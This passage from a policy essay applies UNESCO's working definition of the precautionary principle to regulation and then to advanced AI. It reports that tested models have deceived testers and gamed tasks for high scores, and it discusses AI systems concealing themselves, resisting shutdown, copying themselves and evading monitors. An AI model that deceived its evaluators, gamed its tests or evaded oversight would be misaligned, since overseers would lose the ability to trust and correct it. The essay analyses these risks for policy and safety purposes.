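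He wrote before the COMEST report and was criticizing a rule that demands regulation for almost any possible risk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most versions of the principle are narrower, and that the dangers of regulating and of not regulating are often unequal. The working definition is also narrower, but the objection still applies to it. It sets no minimum number of deaths, and the link between income and health has a plausible mechanism and statistical support, so both arsenic and the cost of removing it can trigger a duty to act.

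The clause on action and inaction prevents this from becoming a contradiction. The definition requires action to "avoid or diminish" harm, and a government can diminish two harms at once, for example by treating the most contaminated supplies first, subsidising poor households and testing private wells. The clause does not provide a way to compare the deaths on each side when the government cannot reduce both.

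Under the experts' distinction between acts and omissions, what precaution requires depends on the legal default, even though that default makes no difference to the people who may die. The distinction favours caution by a company and inaction by a regulator. But if the law requires approval before sale, granting approval is the act, so the distinction favours withholding it.

The philosopher Stephen John offers a better version of the distinction, in which a government's duty not to harm people outweighs its duty to benefit them. This would explain why a death from a badly tested drug might count for more than a death from waiting for a good one. It does not help with the private wells, where the restriction itself exposes people to poison. In such cases officials should leave out the asymmetry and compare the harms on both sides.

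The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that a version of the precautionary principle must not recommend a measure that it would also forbid, and that officials should choose the cheapest measure that passes this test. For example, if officials rule out nuclear power because a catastrophe is possible, they must apply the same standard of evidence to the climate damage from the coal that would replace it.

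Sunstein thought weak versions, such as Rio's, were sensible but that no reasonable person would object to them. The history of asbestos suggests that officials can agree with such a rule and still cite uncertainty as a reason to wait. Other critics say the principle is vague, which is harder to dismiss. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turner and Hartzell examined different formulations in 2004 and found all of them too unclear to guide decisions. UNESCO's experts conceded that their principle is not a decision procedure and cannot guarantee consistency between cases, and they compared it to the law, where every case has its own facts. But courts have precedents and appeals to keep their judgements consistent, and the working definition has neither.

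### Precaution and innovation

Another common objection is that precaution stifles innovation. Inventors learn by trial and error, and many things that now make life safer exist because someone once took a risk.

The experts replied that precaution slows some lines of development and encourages others. Their example was the ban on CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, which governments restricted because of a plausible theory that they were destroying the ozone layer. They said the ban led to many innovations and to cleaner alternatives for practically every use. That was too optimistic, because the hydrofluorocarbons that replaced CFCs in many refrigerators are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down as well. The replacements were still much better for the ozone layer, but they illustrate Sunstein's point about substitute risks.

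Restricting CFCs led to substitutes because people wanted cold food rather than CFCs themselves, and chemists could find other ways to keep food cold. A restriction is less likely to lead to a substitute when the dangerous property is also the useful one, or when nobody knows another way to get the benefit.

There is some reason to doubt that excessive precaution is common. Steel examined cases that critics had cited as examples and found that often there had been no regulation at all. Where there had been some, it was mostly limited and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin. These cases cannot show how many inventions people never attempted because they expected a restriction, which is the loss that critics fear most. Kaivanto (2025) argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that weak versions of the two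 principles are compatible in AI regulation because both require a full account of the losses that errors cause. The working definition already requires much of that account, because under it decision-makers must consider a measure's bad effects, including when an invention never reaches the people it would have helped.

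## How the definition applies to advanced AI

Many people call for precaution about AI, but few use UNESCO's definition. The OECD cites academic work that identified at least 19 definitions of the precautionary principle, and a danger that calls for precaution under one definition may not under another.

### Who has used the definition

The most direct use is in medicine. Botes (2023), in *Regulating scientific and technological uncertainty*, quotes the core sentence of the working definition and lists its tests for morally unacceptable harm. Botes applies these tests to AI programs that analyse human genomes, for example to predict how a cancer will progress. The harms include biased predictions, genetic discrimination and loss of privacy. Botes also proposes 14 criteria for deciding when such a program needs precaution. Because these include power asymmetries and differing perceptions of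 risk, almost any medical use of AI would meet at least one. The working definition is more selective because it covers only harms that are both plausible and morally unacceptable.

COMEST turned to AI in 2019. The abstract of UNESCO's *Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) says the study builds on the commission's work on robots and the Internet of Things, but does not mention COMEST's 2005 report.

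UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021 and apply voluntarily, invokes the precautionary principle without defining it. A passage on the environment calls for evidence that an AI application will have its intended effect, or that its safeguards justify using it. If nobody can provide that evidence, "the precautionary principle must be favoured". Elsewhere the Recommendation asks for measures to prevent "any harm" that might occur. Read literally, this would include minor harms, such as embarrassment over a mistranslation, so the threshold is much lower than the working definition's.

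*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the most ambitious legal argument, using the Rio Declaration to argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction. Rio's wording concerns environmental degradation, so the paper has to show that the principle now covers other dangers. It cites treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, the right to life, and an opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that required states to act on "plausible indications of potential risks". That phrase is close to UNESCO's working definition, but the opinion was about activities on the seabed. The paper also acknowledges that a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. UNESCO's definition fits the paper's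 subject better than Rio's because it directly covers harm to people, but it could not have created the legal duty the paper argues for.

Writers disagree about whether the European Union's AI Act is precautionary. Botes, writing about the draft, contrasts its risk tiers with precaution. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, treats the same tiers as a product of the principle. In the UNESCO experts' terms, both are partly right. Sorting uses of AI by expected risk resembles prevention, because lawmakers must believe they know roughly how dangerous each use is. Requiring developers to test high-risk systems before selling them resembles the experts' rule that whoever proposes a technology should show that it is safe.

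### Loss of control as a chain of events

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. None of these works tests that danger against the five conditions in UNESCO's 2005 report. The application below is therefore new, and neither UNESCO's experts nor the writers above are responsible for its judgements.

The condition about harm is the easiest to meet. Losing control of a highly capable system could kill people, might be irreversible, and would affect people who never agreed to the danger, including later generations. Druzin and colleagues describe a milder outcome, which they rank as much better than the worst case, in which people cannot control a powerful system but it continues to serve their interests. This could still be morally unacceptable under UNESCO's human rights test if a few companies had imposed it on everyone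 else.

The experts also required a scientifically reasonable scenario. Like their example of viruses in transplanted pig organs, the scenario for advanced AI is a series of steps, and it fails if any step fails.

| Link in the chain | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Developers build a system that outperforms human experts in most fields | Rapid progress, but experts disagree about the timing |
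| 2. The system acts in ways its developers did not intend | Seen in tests of current systems |
| 3. People fail to notice in time | Partly seen, in simulations |
| 4. The system prevents people from correcting it or shutting it down | Unproven |
| 5. The harm is grave and permanent | Unproven |

Tests of current systems have shown the second link many times. For example, models have deceived their testers or exploited a flaw in a task to get a high score without doing the work. Because the testers noticed, these cases are also evidence that people can catch such behaviour in time.

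Later models may be harder to switch off. Druzin and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently advanced system might conceal its presence so that nobody tries to do so. Deception in simulated tests gives this idea some support, but a model that briefly fools a tester may not be able to fool everyone for long.

This chain may be more likely to hold than its length suggests, although it is long, like the one for the pig viruses. Its links are not independent, because a system capable enough to hide its behaviour is also more likely to be able to resist correction. If the third and fourth links each had a one in ten chance of holding and were unrelated, both would hold one time in 100. If the same ability produced both, the chance of both holding could be close to one in ten.

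### Whether the mechanism is too new

An AI system more capable than any person would certainly be new, and UNESCO's experts counted it against a hypothesis if it relied on radically new and unknown mechanisms. In 2024, the Chamber of Progress opposed a California AI safety bill and dismissed the dangers of such systems as "speculative fiction", in a statement that Druzin and colleagues quote.

The experts' rule is about mechanisms, however, and a new technology can cause harm through familiar ones. Nobody had seen a transplanted pig heart start an epidemic, but viruses were already known to spread. Most parts of the loss-of-control scenario are similarly familiar. People often give instructions that fail to capture what they want. Druzin and colleagues give the example of Amelia Bedelia, a housekeeper in a children's book who is told to dust the furniture and covers it with dust. A system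 that is switched off will usually fail to reach its goal, so avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal. Software can copy itself to other machines, as computer viruses have done for decades.

Some versions of the scenario assume physical powers that no known technology provides. In one, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine told to make paper clips turns everything in the universe into paper clips or machines for making them. An official applying the experts' rule could reject that story as a forecast because of this assumption. The official could not use the same reason to reject a scenario in which a system copies itself widely and people cannot remove it without shutting down power grids that depend on it.

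Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, raises a different doubt in a 2025 essay. It accepts that the possible harm is serious enough for precaution, but questions whether scientists know enough about that harm, because experts disagree so strongly about AI's future. The European Environment Agency takes nearly the opposite view of new technologies in general, and considers the principle particularly relevant when far more is unknown than known.

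The two views are easier to reconcile under the working definition than under the Rio and Wingspread versions that the essay discusses. Experts can disagree about how likely a harm is and still agree that it is plausible. But Druzin and colleagues place human extinction from AI among the threats whose existence scientists dispute, and the evidence for its later links is weaker than the evidence for the pig viruses was in 2005. Scientists had by then demonstrated four of the seven links for the pig viruses, whereas the last two links for AI depend mainly on argument. The AI scenario still passes the experts' test, though not easily, because it has a describable mechanism and some support from experiments.

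### What the probability estimates can support

If experts could reliably estimate the chance of losing control, prevention rather than precaution would apply, and governments could decide how much risk to accept. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That survey asked only whether such a catastrophe was plausible. Druzin and colleagues also attribute to its respondents an estimate of 10 per cent or higher for the odds of extinction, but that figure comes from another survey with different respondents. The first survey's result is therefore relevant to whether precaution applies, but it does not provide a probability.

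The second survey gives percentages, but nobody can check them against past cases the way an insurer can check estimates against fire records, because there is no record of people building systems more capable than themselves. The situation therefore counts as *uncertainty*, and more estimates from specialists would not change that.

Nobody can reliably predict when superhuman AI will arrive either. Druzin and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who considers its timing less predictable than that of climate change. He adds that it might therefore arrive considerably sooner than expected, as nuclear fission did. Even a reliable date would concern only the first link, because someone could expect superhuman AI soon and still expect people to stay in control.

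Uncertainty about the probability of extinction has more effect on how much to do than on whether to do anything. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, and a chance of one in 100,000 means 80,000. Either figure would justify an inexpensive safety measure. But if a measure delayed medical advances that would have saved a million lives, it would look worthwhile at the higher probability and far too harmful at the lower one.

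The timing matters more for the condition about urgency. The Chemical Weapons Convention took just over four years to enter into force after countries began signing it in 1993. At the same pace, an AI treaty signed at the end of 2026 would take effect in 2031. That would be too late if superhuman AI arrived in 2030, but in time if it arrived in 2040. Since nobody knows which date is closer to the truth, putting off the negotiations would be risky.

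### Learning about a system before building it

The remaining condition is that researchers cannot soon reduce the uncertainty without increasing ignorance about something else. AI researchers have more options than transplant researchers had, because they can study weaker systems, confine them to simulations and run the same test thousands of times. Some questions may become matters of ordinary risk. For example, testers can measure how often a given monitor misses a particular kind of forbidden action.

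Nobody can measure in this way whether the result will still hold for a much more capable system. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of attempts by today's models may catch far fewer by a model that can work out how the monitor operates. UNESCO's experts worried about narrow studies, and a similar problem arises here. If developers train a model until it stops failing one test for deception, its score improves, but they may have taught it to deceive in ways the test cannot detect, which would leave them knowing less about the model than before.

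Tests on a finished model are also limited because its developer has to build the model before running them. This is acceptable if the danger begins when a company releases a system to the public. But if a system could escape during training or internal use, building it for the final test would create the danger the test was supposed to measure. Research on weaker models can reduce the uncertainty, but it probably cannot remove the part that matters most, so this condition is only partly met.

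### Prohibition or conditions on release

Together, the conditions support some precautionary action, but it is difficult to choose which measure to take. Late in 2025 a coalition of scientists, policymakers, faith leaders and others called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that development could proceed safely and controllably. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, published in *Transformer* early in 2026, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, urges Britain to lead negotiations for an international agreement. He does not mention the precautionary principle.

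A narrower measure would let companies develop such systems but forbid them to release one until it had passed certain tests. The Health Council of the Netherlands counts such preconditions as precaution, along with restrictions, the development of alternatives and further research. American drug approval is a possible model. AEI says developers must test a drug in laboratories and then in supervised trials, show that it meets safety standards, and keep monitoring it after approval.

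The proportionate measure depends largely on when the danger begins. If it begins with public release, release conditions deal with it, and a prohibition gives up benefits unnecessarily. Release conditions come too late if the danger begins during training, but a government could then license each larger training run only after the previous model had passed its tests. Licensing would be closer than a prohibition to what UNESCO's experts called a robust strategy, because it would be reasonable whether the danger turned out to be small or large. If a single step in training could take a system from safe to uncontrollable, however, licensing would fail and a prohibition would be better.

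The prohibition's consensus requirement is hard to reconcile with the experts' willingness to accept some risk. A few dissenting scientists could keep the prohibition in force indefinitely, just as officials once used incomplete evidence to delay controls on asbestos. A published standard of proof would be easier to apply. The requirement for public support fits the definition much better, because the definition requires a participatory choice. Release tests that a company settled privately with a regulator would not be chosen in a participatory way.

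Enforcement would be difficult under either measure. Hunt points to Cold War nuclear agreements and to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98 per cent of countries have ratified. Druzin and colleagues note that inspectors can monitor the production of nuclear weapons, whereas AI is code that can run wherever there is enough computing power. Training the most capable systems is easier to monitor because it takes enormous data centres. But nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce superintelligence, so inspectors would have to enforce a substitute, such as a limit on the amount of computing used, which would become outdated as methods improved. The experts' warning about unenforced bans applies here, because a prohibition that only open and cautious developers obeyed would leave the work to the others. Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would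 support a pause if other companies and countries joined it.

A regulator can enforce release conditions more easily, because a company that wants customers has to make itself known. But the company could still use an unreleased system for its own research, and a developer in another country could publish a model for anyone to download.

The benefits that people would lose also differ. Ethics Unwrapped mentions AI's contributions to vaccine development and to predicting protein shapes as examples of benefits that restrictions could prevent. Neither required superintelligence, and Hunt wants beneficial applications to continue, so a prohibition limited to superintelligence would still permit that kind of work. It would delay discoveries that only a more capable system could make, and some people would die of diseases that such a system might have cured. The working definition requires decision-makers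 to count those deaths. People can lose much less under release conditions when developers can fix the problem, because the benefits are then delayed only for as long as the repair takes.

AEI would regulate specific uses of language models, and argues that this is likely to work better than general rules. The argument is strong for most harms. A medical regulator knows what a dangerous diagnosis looks like, and a bank regulator knows how a lender can discriminate, while an agency responsible for AI in general may understand neither. But case-by-case regulation works poorly for loss of control, which could arise from a system's general abilities before anyone had chosen a use for it. The medical regulator would have no reason to inspect a model that its developer was using only to write software. Rules for specific uses and rules for the most capable systems therefore address different dangers,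 and a government could adopt both.

### Harm to AI systems themselves

By 2026 some people were also arguing for precaution on behalf of AI systems, in case some of these systems are conscious and can suffer. The working definition cannot support this argument, even with proof that an AI system suffers, because it covers only harm to humans or the environment.

A wider principle could cover possible harm to AI systems themselves. In 2017 the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposed one for animals that kept the structure of the Rio Declaration's precautionary rule but applied it to doubt about whether a species is sentient. A version for AI would need its own standard of plausibility, since a program trained on human writing can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any.

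The wider principle could also conflict with precaution about loss of control, because confining, retraining or shutting down a conscious system might harm it. UNESCO's definition requires whoever chooses a precautionary measure to consider its moral implications. Officials could therefore weigh a system's possible suffering when deciding how to control it, although that suffering could not be their reason for acting.
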